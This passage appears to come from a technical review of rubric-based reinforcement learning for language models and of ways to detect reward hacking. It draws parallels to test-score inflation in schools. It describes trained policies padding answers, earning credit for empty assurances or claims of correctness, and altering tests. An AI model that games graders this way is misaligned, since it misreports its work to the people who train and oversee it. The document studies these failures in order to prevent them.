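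Grouping criteria can be useful even though Kleinberg and Raghavan's theorem shows that a weighted sum with the right weights can do whatever any other reasonable rule can. The right weights depend on how easily the policy can fake each criterion, which the trainer doesn't know and which changes during training. The theorem also assumes marks that rise smoothly with effort, while the verdicts are yes or no. In the experiment, tripling the weight of the critical criteria didn't help, although other weights might have. The limit on faking also applies to groups, so requiring every criterion in a group doesn't make the work worthwhile if the policy can fake them all with less effort than the work takes.

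Another control was a penalty for drifting away from the original model. With the weighted sum, the penalty restored appropriateness only when it was strong enough to stop most of the learning. A moderate penalty combined with ProRubric gave an appropriateness of 48.0 and a coverage of 30.5, which is a better compromise for a cautious trainer than any row in the table.

The other control used no reinforcement learning. The researchers fine-tuned the model on answers from the dataset that supplied the medical rubrics, each the best of six by rubric score. Appropriateness rose to 66.3, and coverage was about the same as with ProRubric. The gain may be partly due to whichever model wrote those answers, but it fits the difference between using a rubric as an indicator and using it as an incentive. Choosing the best of six ordinary answers puts far less pressure on a rubric than hundreds of updates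 do. However, fine-tuning lowered the model's score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, from 41.1 to 36.0.

### When the policy rarely completes a group

Conjunctive groups bring back the problem of all-or-nothing rewards. For a rubric with six independent criteria of equal weight, the table gives the chance that eight rollouts all get the same reward, in which case GRPO has no training signal.

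| How the six criteria count | Each met 50% of the time | Each met 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Separately | 0.01% | 0.06% |
| In three groups of two | 0.2% | 38% |
| In two groups of three | 12% | 88% |
| In one group of six | 88% | Over 99.9% |

In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, putting the whole rubric into a single group gave every rollout the same reward in 63–66% of rollout groups. Coverage was 33.5, compared with 35.0 for ProRubric, and appropriateness was the same. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) notes that many ties also arise before any grouping, when a judge's graded scores are turned into passes and failures. If a policy seldom completes a rubric group, the trainer can start with graded credit for each group, which did no worse in the experiment.

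Grouping can also make judging harder. ProRubric's judge gives one verdict for a whole group, and the most common mistake Mahmoud and colleagues found was accepting a compound requirement when only part of it was met. It would be safer to get a separate verdict on each criterion and multiply the verdicts in a program, but none of the variants in the experiment did this.

*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) uses a narrower rule. It keeps the weighted sum but sets the reward to zero if an answer fails any essential criterion, or only partly meets two or more of them. If the incident rubric made naming the unsafe tables essential, the report with only easy points would score 0. If rollouts met that criterion 20% of the time, all eight would fail it in 17% of groups, less than half the rate of ties for three pairs. The drawback is that easy extra points count at full weight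 again once an answer meets the essential criteria.

A gentler repair stops a quality with many criteria from dominating. Xia, Xu and Shi (2026), in *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, found that the total rubric score kept rising during training on chat tasks while the score on conciseness criteria steadily fell. They therefore sort the criteria into broad qualities, such as factual reliability and communication style, and compute a separate advantage for each quality within the group of rollouts. They then average these advantages with equal weight, so nine criteria on one quality count no more than a single criterion on another.

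Late in training, this method averaged 72.5 on Arena-Hard, a chat benchmark, compared with 67.4 for the usual reward. Rubric Dropout, which drops random criteria from the reward, reached 69.5 at best. On HealthBench, whose training rubrics were more balanced, the new method gained only 1.9 points and did about as well as Rubric Dropout. Its equal weights discard the examiner's priorities, and dividing by the spread within each quality can magnify noise when the rollouts barely differ. It also keeps partial credit, so points on one quality can still make up for failure on another.

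### Where adding up points did less harm

The damage in medicine doesn't carry over to every kind of task. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, the researchers trained separate models in four areas and scored them on the same four questions about appropriateness, for example whether the answer addresses the main request first. The changes after training with a weighted sum were:

| Area | Change in appropriateness |
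|---|---|
| Medicine | −28.9 |
| Science | −11.2 |
| Dialogue | −7.1 |
| Writing | +16.0 |

Two judges who compared whole answers without a rubric preferred the trained model in dialogue and writing. In science, one judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, chose the trained model in about 99% of the pairs it decided, while the other, GPT-5.6 Luna, chose the untrained one in 90%. The trained model's science answers were more complete but less focused, and the two judges valued completeness differently. For such tasks, a trainer has to decide how much to value extra material before calling the result reward hacking.

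Part of the pattern depends on what the criteria ask for. In medicine, merely naming an item earned about a third as much credit as adding real but unrequested content. In science, where a criterion might require a derivation, naming an item earned nothing. But adding unrequested content earned substantial credit in all four areas, including writing, so this doesn't explain why writing improved, and the researchers leave that question open. The tasks differed along with the rubrics, and four areas are too few to separate their effects.

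Grouping can also be the wrong choice. On ResearchQA, where a good answer covers many findings, ProRubric scored 61.1 and the weighted sum scored 62.9. When each extra item has its own value, rewarding items separately is reasonable.

### Credit for empty assurances

None of these rules helps if the judge gives credit for something that isn't in the answer. *MetaRubric* describes a patient who asks how often to have checkups after a heart procedure and whether the schedule varies by region. One criterion requires the model to ask where the patient lives. The model says only that guidelines differ between regions, but the judge marks the criterion as met.

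To measure how common such credit is, the researchers took 1,000 answers that had earned credit for a particular criterion. They removed everything the criterion required, kept the general statements, and had the answers judged again. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit to 82.0% of them, and GPT-5.4-mini to 69.8%. When they removed general statements instead, the two judges kept the credit for 93.1% and 95.0% of answers, respectively. The required content therefore affected the verdict, but far less than it should have.

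*MetaRubric* replaces the single verdict with three scores between 0 and 1. They measure whether the answer fulfils the criterion, whether it contains the required information or action, and whether the available evidence supports it. The credit is the lowest of the three. An answer that mentions regional differences might get 0.9 for fulfilling the criterion but 0 for containing the required information, so it earns nothing. Taking the lowest score applies the logic of a conjunctive group inside one criterion.

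The method also revises the rubric in stages as the policy changes. A language model reads recent answers and proposes clearer wording for a criterion, such as "asks for the patient's location" instead of "considers the patient's location". The trainers keep the change only if it brings verdicts closer to a reference panel's and a separate review finds the requirement unchanged.

On a difficult part of HealthBench, a 4-billion-parameter model scored 8.8 before training, 10.6 after ordinary GRPO and 13.0 with the full method. Freezing the rubric's wording and weights lowered the full method's score by 3.2 points, more than the 1.2 points lost by removing both the three-part credit and a cap on answers that make unsupported claims. Retraining from scratch on the final rubric gave only 9.0, so the benefit seems to come from revising the rubric alongside the policy, but each result comes from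 a single run. A variant of GRPO that, among other changes, leaves out division by the spread of rewards reached 13.3 on the same test without changing the rubric. The deletion test is better evidence than these scores, and a trainer can use it to choose a judge before training begins.

### Attacking the rubric before training

*MetaRubric* waits for the policy to reveal weak criteria. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, look for them in advance with a method called RubricArmor, which alternates between attack and repair:

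1. A language model writes an answer that should satisfy every criterion but contains a serious defect.
2. The judge scores the answer with the rubric. If it gets full marks, a second model checks that the defect is real and makes the answer substantially worse.
3. Another model revises the rubric to catch the defect.
4. The method accepts the revision only if the bad answer now loses points and a reviewer finds that the other valid criteria are intact.

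The process stops after seven rounds, or earlier if several rounds in a row produce no accepted revision. In one of the researchers' examples, a rubric for a question about the capital of France checks only that the answer says Paris. An answer that also says Paris is in Asia gets full marks, so the repair adds a check for that error.

The researchers tested the rubrics on pairs of answers where the better one was known. Rubrics that a model wrote directly picked the better answer 70.1% of the time, compared with 77.1% for the repaired rubrics and 74.0% for the strongest competing method. When the attacking model only described possible defects instead of writing out bad answers, accuracy was 71.7%. The repairs did more than lengthen the rubrics, since the average number of criteria on one benchmark grew only from 4.4 to 4.7.

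The gains in training were less even. Yang and colleagues trained three small models on 2,000 prompts and compared the results on five measures. RubricArmor came first in 13 of the 15 comparisons, sometimes narrowly. On a version of AlpacaEval that corrects for length, it raised one model's win rate from 15.6% to 24.3%, against 22.8% for the next best method. Another model reached 42.4% with RubricArmor and 42.2% with the next best method. The researchers did not track whether the policies exploited the rubrics during training, so the evidence that the repairs prevent reward hacking is indirect. An attacking model may also miss weaknesses that a policy would find by trying thousands of answers.

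A model could exploit the incident rubric immediately by writing a report that tells people to stop using every table in the company. The report would meet the hard criterion about damage, and a careless judge might give it full marks for that group of criteria. The school rule against listing fixes this by requiring the report to name the damaged tables and no others.

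## Checking that a rising score means better work

Even a repaired rubric can have weaknesses that only appear during training, so a trainer needs a way to check whether a rising score reflects better work. Education researchers have studied the same question since the 1980s, when many American states and school districts began holding teachers and schools accountable for test results. They found score inflation, in which scores on the test used for accountability rise more than pupils' mastery of the subject.

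### A district that changed its test

Koretz, Linn and colleagues (1991), in *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement*, studied third-grade pupils in a large, poor urban district. The district used one commercial multiple-choice test until 1986, then switched to another. In 1990, the researchers gave the old test to 840 pupils in 36 schools. Scores are in school years and tenths of a year, and the national midpoint for pupils at that time of year was 3.7.

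| Year | Mathematics test | Score of the median school |
|---|---|---|
| 1986 | Old test, in its last year of use | 4.25 |
| 1987 | New test, in its first year | 3.7 |
| 1990 | New test, in its fourth year | 4.3 |
| 1990 | Old test, given again by the researchers | 3.83 |

The district's reports showed scores dropping when the test changed and then fully recovering. But on the old test, pupils in 1990 were about four months behind those of 1986. After the researchers put the two 1990 results on norms set at about the same time, the median school scored six months lower on the old test than on the new one. Five of the 36 schools scored at least a year lower.

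Pupils might have tried less hard on a test that didn't count, so the researchers gave about 135 pupils a second version of the new test, which didn't count either. The median scores were within a month of the official ones, so low effort is unlikely to explain the fall in scores. Changes in the schools' ethnic make-up were related to the fall at individual schools, but these changes averaged almost zero, so they can't explain the overall fall.

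The interpretation is still disputed. *Source of Lake Wobegon* attributes score inflation to lax test security, whether or not the stakes are high. Results on the second version of the test are some evidence against leaked questions, because pupils who had seen the official questions should have done worse on new ones. However, pupils took the second version a few weeks later, and the extra practice could have hidden such a drop. Outsiders can't settle the matter because the researchers had promised not to identify the district or its tests. The reading results also fit the interpretation less well. Reading scores on the old test also fell by four months, but scores on the new test had barely risen, and in 1990 the median school did about equally well on both.

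When scores rise more on one test than on a second, the second test isn't necessarily the accurate one. In Texas, fourth-graders' reading scores on the state test rose by 0.31 to 0.49 standard deviations between 1994 and 1998, depending on the ethnic group. On the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), which has no consequences for schools, they rose by 0.13 to 0.15. *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* (Klein, Hamilton and colleagues, 2000) reports these figures along with a caution from the testing researcher Robert Linn that such a gap "does not prove that NAEP is right". The tests may cover different skills. Scores can also be inflated even when students have made real progress. In fourth-grade mathematics, Texas improved much faster than the country on NAEP, and its scores on the state test rose faster still.

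### Audit questions

Separate tests are expensive, and often no suitable one exists. Koretz and Béguin (2010), in *Self-Monitoring Assessments for Educational Accountability Systems*, therefore propose adding audit questions to the main test that cover the same subject but avoid the patterns teachers can predict. For example, questions about Pythagoras's theorem usually have whole-number answers, so a preparation book advised pupils to look for triangles with sides in the ratios 3:4:5 and 5:12:13. Koretz, Jennings and colleagues (2016), in *Auditing for Score Inflation Using Self-Monitoring Assessments*, suggest including a calculator question whose answer isn't a whole number. A pupil can still answer it using the theorem, but probably not from memorized ratios.

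The 2016 paper tested audit questions in New York State, where eighth-grade mathematics scores had risen nearly seven times as much on the state test as on the national test. In many of the trials, the gap between scores on ordinary and audit questions was larger where earlier research predicts more coaching, such as among pupils who had just missed the passing level the year before. Other trials found no such pattern. Most had only a few audit questions per pupil, so a short audit that finds no inflation is weak evidence that there is none.

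Koretz and Béguin distinguish audits of content, which cover what the main test leaves out, from audits of style, which test the same content in another way. Teachers also teach to rubrics. One teacher said, "What's in the rubrics gets done, and what isn't doesn't." A rubric therefore needs both kinds of audit.

Suppose a rubric for incident reports rewards a link to the relevant log entry. A style audit could ask whether the linked entry actually shows the fault. A content audit could ask whether the report contains any false statement, if the rubric never mentions that. Neither criterion should affect the reward. The trainer can then compare four measurements on tasks that are not in the training set:

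| Training judge, rewarded criteria | Stronger judge, rewarded criteria | Stronger judge, audit criteria | Finished tasks | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rises | Rises | Rises | Rise | The work is improving |
| Rises | Flat or falls | Flat or falls | Flat | The policy exploits the training judge's mistakes |
| Rises | Rises | Flat or falls | Flat | The policy exploits what the rubric leaves out |
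| Rises | Rises | Rises | Flat or fall | The policy does better partial work but doesn't finish |

The last column should count only complete successes, such as pipelines that pass every test, so that readers can see when partial credit has raised the score but few or no tasks were completed.

### A training judge and a stronger judge

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tracked the first two of these measurements throughout training. They trained models of three sizes on medical and science rubrics, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 updates, GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the same answers to questions from other benchmarks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 cost about 20 times as much, so it was affordable for audits but not for training.

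For the largest, 8-billion-parameter model, both judges' medical scores rose at first. Around update 240, the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% and then fell, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell about 22 points from its peak. If the stronger judge were always too strict by the same amount, its scores would be lower throughout, but they wouldn't fall while the training judge's scores rose. They could fall if the stronger judge became stricter as the policy's style changed, so people should check some of the answers too.

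By update 600, the training judge passed 87.7% of the medical criteria, but the stronger judge rejected 47% of those passes. On science, the stronger judge rejected 48% of the training judge's passes. The reverse, where the training judge failed a criterion that the stronger judge passed, happened on at most 3% of criteria. Meanwhile, the average reward on the medical training questions was about 98%, so anyone tracking only the reward would have thought the training was working.

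### Leaving out random criteria

Yang and colleagues' remedy, Rubric Dropout, removes a random 30% or 50% of each rubric's criteria at each update. All rollouts in a group are scored on the same remaining criteria, so their rewards stay comparable. Audits use the full rubric.

Suppose one report leads its group by 4 points because of a single 4-point criterion, and another leads by 4 points because of four 1-point criteria. If each criterion has an even chance of being left out, both leads average 2 points. But the standard deviation of the lead is 2 points for the first report and 1 point for the second, so a report that depends on one trick gets a less reliable reward. The researchers offer this as a motivation for the method and don't claim to have shown that it explains the results.

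The table gives the stronger judge's average score between updates 400 and 600.

| Model and subject | Full rubric | 30% left out | 50% left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters, medicine | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| 8 billion parameters, science | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4 billion parameters, medicine | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| 4 billion parameters, science | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7 billion parameters, medicine | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
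| 1.7 billion parameters, science | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

The science gains are fairly convincing because they appear at every size, but the medical gains are not, since nearly every result comes from one run. The one setting that was run twice scored 26.2 and 23.1, a difference larger than any medical gain in the table. Leaving out 60% of the criteria did slightly worse than using them all. So did POW3R, which gives more weight to criteria whose verdicts vary, although this version lacked the original's category balancing and gradual adjustment.

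Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method. If a rubric states one requirement in three ways and each version has a 50% chance of being dropped, all three are dropped only one time in eight. Yang and colleagues therefore also tried dropping similarly worded criteria together, which raised the stronger judge's score by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points.

Even with dropout, scores declined after their peak. On science, the largest model peaked at 67.5% around update 200 when trained with the full rubric. By update 600, that run had fallen to about 46%, and the dropout run was at 53%. Stopping the full-rubric run near its peak would have worked better than training with dropout to update 600, but the trainer could have found that peak only by auditing during training.

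### Full marks for claims of correctness

A judge can also give so many full marks that the reward stops distinguishing between answers. This happened in one run in *OPD Before RL* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026), a study of how to prepare a small model for rubric training. One method fine-tuned the small model on answers from a larger model that had seen the rubric and been told to maximize the score. In the other method, on-policy distillation, the small model wrote its own answers and learned to match the larger model's probabilities for each next token. Both versions then trained on rubric rewards.

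After 600 updates on science questions, the fine-tuned version averaged 0.830. In 41.2% of groups, all eight answers received full rubric credit, so the rubric gave no signal, just as when every rollout fails. Many of these answers didn't deserve the credit. When asked to derive a formula in statistical physics, the model got full marks for stating that it had presented the derivation, that the answer was at least 7,000 words long and that it met the rubric criteria. The distilled version wrote out actual formulas and got 0.648.

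Wang and colleagues searched for such claims and found them in 75.2% of the fine-tuned version's answers, compared with 1.7% of the distilled version's. They then had the same judge regrade the flagged answers under stricter rules:

1. The judge gives no credit for a claim that the answer is correct or complete.
2. For each content criterion that it passes, it quotes the supporting text.
3. A further check removes the credit if the quotation is missing from the answer, is only a heading, or merely asks for the content.

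The fine-tuned version's average fell from 0.830 to 0.404. Nearly all of the drop came from the judge's new verdicts, and checking the quotations lowered the average by only a further 0.018. The same judge could therefore recognize most of the empty answers once its instructions specified what to look for.

The distilled version's score barely changed, from 0.894 to 0.889, but this is weak evidence that its answers were sound. Only 1.7% of them were flagged, so regrading could hardly have changed the average. In a fairer comparison, GPT-4o-mini applied similar rules to every answer on held-out questions. The distilled version still scored higher, but by a smaller margin, with 0.735 against 0.682 for a 3-billion-parameter model and 0.829 against 0.815 for a 7-billion-parameter one.

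Searching for known phrases also misses new tricks. In another run, the larger model's instructions said nothing about maximizing the score. The trained model wrote outlines such as "Provide a quantitative example" instead of giving one, and regrading lowered its score from 0.677 to 0.362. Requiring quotations for every answer from the start is safer, but a quotation shows only that the content is there, and the content may be false.

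### Unusual patterns of verdicts

Two further checks use the pattern of verdicts. Psychometricians designed them for people taking tests, and applying them to a policy in training, as in the examples below, is a proposal.

Person-fit statistics measure how surprising one test taker's pattern is. Suppose an incident rubric has five criteria with equal discriminations and these difficulties: giving the time of the failure (−2), naming the program that failed (−1), explaining the cause (0), listing the damaged records (1) and specifying a check that would have caught the fault (2). Under the Rasch model, quality cancels out when two reports have the same total. The probability of a pattern is then proportional to

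exp(−sum of the difficulties of the criteria met)

This quantity is e³ for a report that meets only the two easiest criteria and e⁻³, which is 403 times smaller, for one that meets only the two hardest. Of the reports that meet exactly two criteria, about 56% should meet the easiest two and one in 720 should meet the hardest two.

A flag for the rare pattern should lead someone to read the run, but shouldn't automatically lower its reward. The agent may have listed every table in the company as damaged and recommended a standard check without investigating. An unusual pattern can also come from good work, as with the agent that repaired the pipeline by restoring an older library without reproducing the crash.

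Person fit does not detect the most successful exploitation. Only one pattern of scores gives full marks, so a report that falsely appears to meet all five criteria has the same pattern as one that really meets them. A report padded to meet all the easy criteria and none of the hard ones also fits the model perfectly.

### Criteria that become too easy

Tests of differential item functioning (DIF) look at one criterion across many runs. A criterion shows DIF if two groups of equal ability pass it at different rates. For a policy, the groups can be its reports before and after training, matched on their quality according to the audit criteria. Suppose two rewarded criteria, explaining the cause and linking to the log, had the same pass rates before training:

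| Quality on the audit criteria | Either criterion before training | Explains the cause, after training | Links to the log, after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20% | 20% | 69% |
| Middle | 50% | 50% | 90% |
| High | 80% | 80% | 97% |
| All reports | 41% | 59% | 89% |

Training also changed the mix of reports, from 50% low quality, 30% middle and 20% high to 20%, 30% and 50%. That fully explains the rise from 41% to 59% for the cause, because reports of the same quality pass as often as before. It doesn't explain the rise to 89% for the link, because the odds of including a link are now nine times as high at every level of quality. This is equivalent to lowering the criterion's difficulty by ln 9, or about 2.2. The Mantel-Haenszel procedure, which Briggs explains in *Differential Item Functioning*, combines the odds ratios from all the levels into one estimate.

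The result shows that credit for the link has become easier to earn than quality predicts, but it doesn't show why. The policy may have learned to paste links, or it may have become better at searching logs. Briggs makes the same point about exams, where an item must show DIF to be biased, but DIF alone doesn't prove bias.

Koretz and McCaffrey's *Using IRT DIF Methods to Evaluate the Validity of Score Gains* (2005) explored a similar use in schools, comparing changes in DIF on the national mathematics test in five states with large gains and five with small ones.

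Matching on the rewarded criteria can hide exploitation. In the Rasch model, the log-odds of a pass are quality minus difficulty (θ − b), so if exploitation lowers every difficulty by 1, the verdicts look the same as if quality had risen by 1. No analysis of the rewarded criteria alone can distinguish the two. Exam boards have the same problem when they reuse questions to keep the scale constant from year to year. Koretz and Béguin explain that if coaching has made the reused questions easier, the whole scale shifts and the inflation becomes invisible. Matching on audit criteria avoids this problem unless exploitation affects them too, for example when a confident tone sways the judge on every criterion. Detecting that requires a different judge, a person or a count of finished tasks.

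Penfield, Gattamorta and Childs (2009), in *An NCME Instructional Module on Using Differential Step Functioning*, recommend checking each step of a stepped score separately, because a single result for the whole item doesn't show which scores are affected. In the pipeline example, suppose training teaches the agent to replace careful repairs with the quick patches described earlier, which fix the failing case more often but then fail more of the tests. Among runs that find the cause, the average score rises from 2.90 to 3.04, while the rate of finished repairs falls from 40% to 24%. Checking each step would show both the gain on the failing case and the loss on the tests.

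### An audit procedure

1. Before training, set aside two collections of tasks that the policy will never train on. Use one for regular audits and keep the other for the final evaluation, because picking the best of many checkpoints favours lucky ones.
2. Write audit criteria of both kinds and keep them out of the reward. Estimate their difficulties from the untrained policy's runs, and add new ones when someone discovers a new trick.
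3. Calibrate the training judge and a stronger judge against people, and fix both versions. Have both quote evidence for every content criterion they pass.
4. Every 20 updates or so, save the policy and run it on the audit tasks. Record the four measurements in the earlier table, the length of the answers, and the share of passes that the stronger judge rejects. The exploitation rate and the log-probability gap can supplement these.
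5. In the training data, count the groups in which every rollout gets full marks, and regrade a sample of them.
6. Test each rewarded criterion for DIF, and each step of a task scored in levels. Read the runs behind the largest shifts, those with the strangest patterns, and a random sample, since exploitation of every criterion at once won't trigger a flag.
7. At every few audits, have people compare whole pieces of work from the current policy and an earlier one, without the rubric and without knowing which is which.

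The number of audit tasks determines how small a decline the trainer can detect. With 200 tasks and a finishing rate near 50%, the difference between two checkpoints has a standard error of about 5 percentage points if their results are independent. Using the same tasks each time usually reduces the standard error, but a decline of 2 points would still be hard to distinguish from chance.

The trainer should also decide in advance when to stop. The thresholds below are suggestions and do not come from experiments:

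| Condition | Response |
|---|---|
| The stronger judge's score, or the score on audit criteria, stays below its best value by more than the margin of error for three audits | Stop and go back to the best checkpoint |
| The training score rises for five audits while the share of finished tasks stays flat or falls | Stop and change the partial credit |
| All rollouts get full marks in more than a quarter of groups, and regrading removes much of the credit | Stop and repair the judge's instructions |
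| All rollouts get full marks in more than a quarter of groups, and regrading confirms the credit | Replace those tasks with harder ones |
| People prefer the earlier policy's work | Stop, even if every automatic score is still rising |
| Violations of a critical requirement, such as altered tests, become more common | Stop immediately and discard the checkpoints since the increase began |
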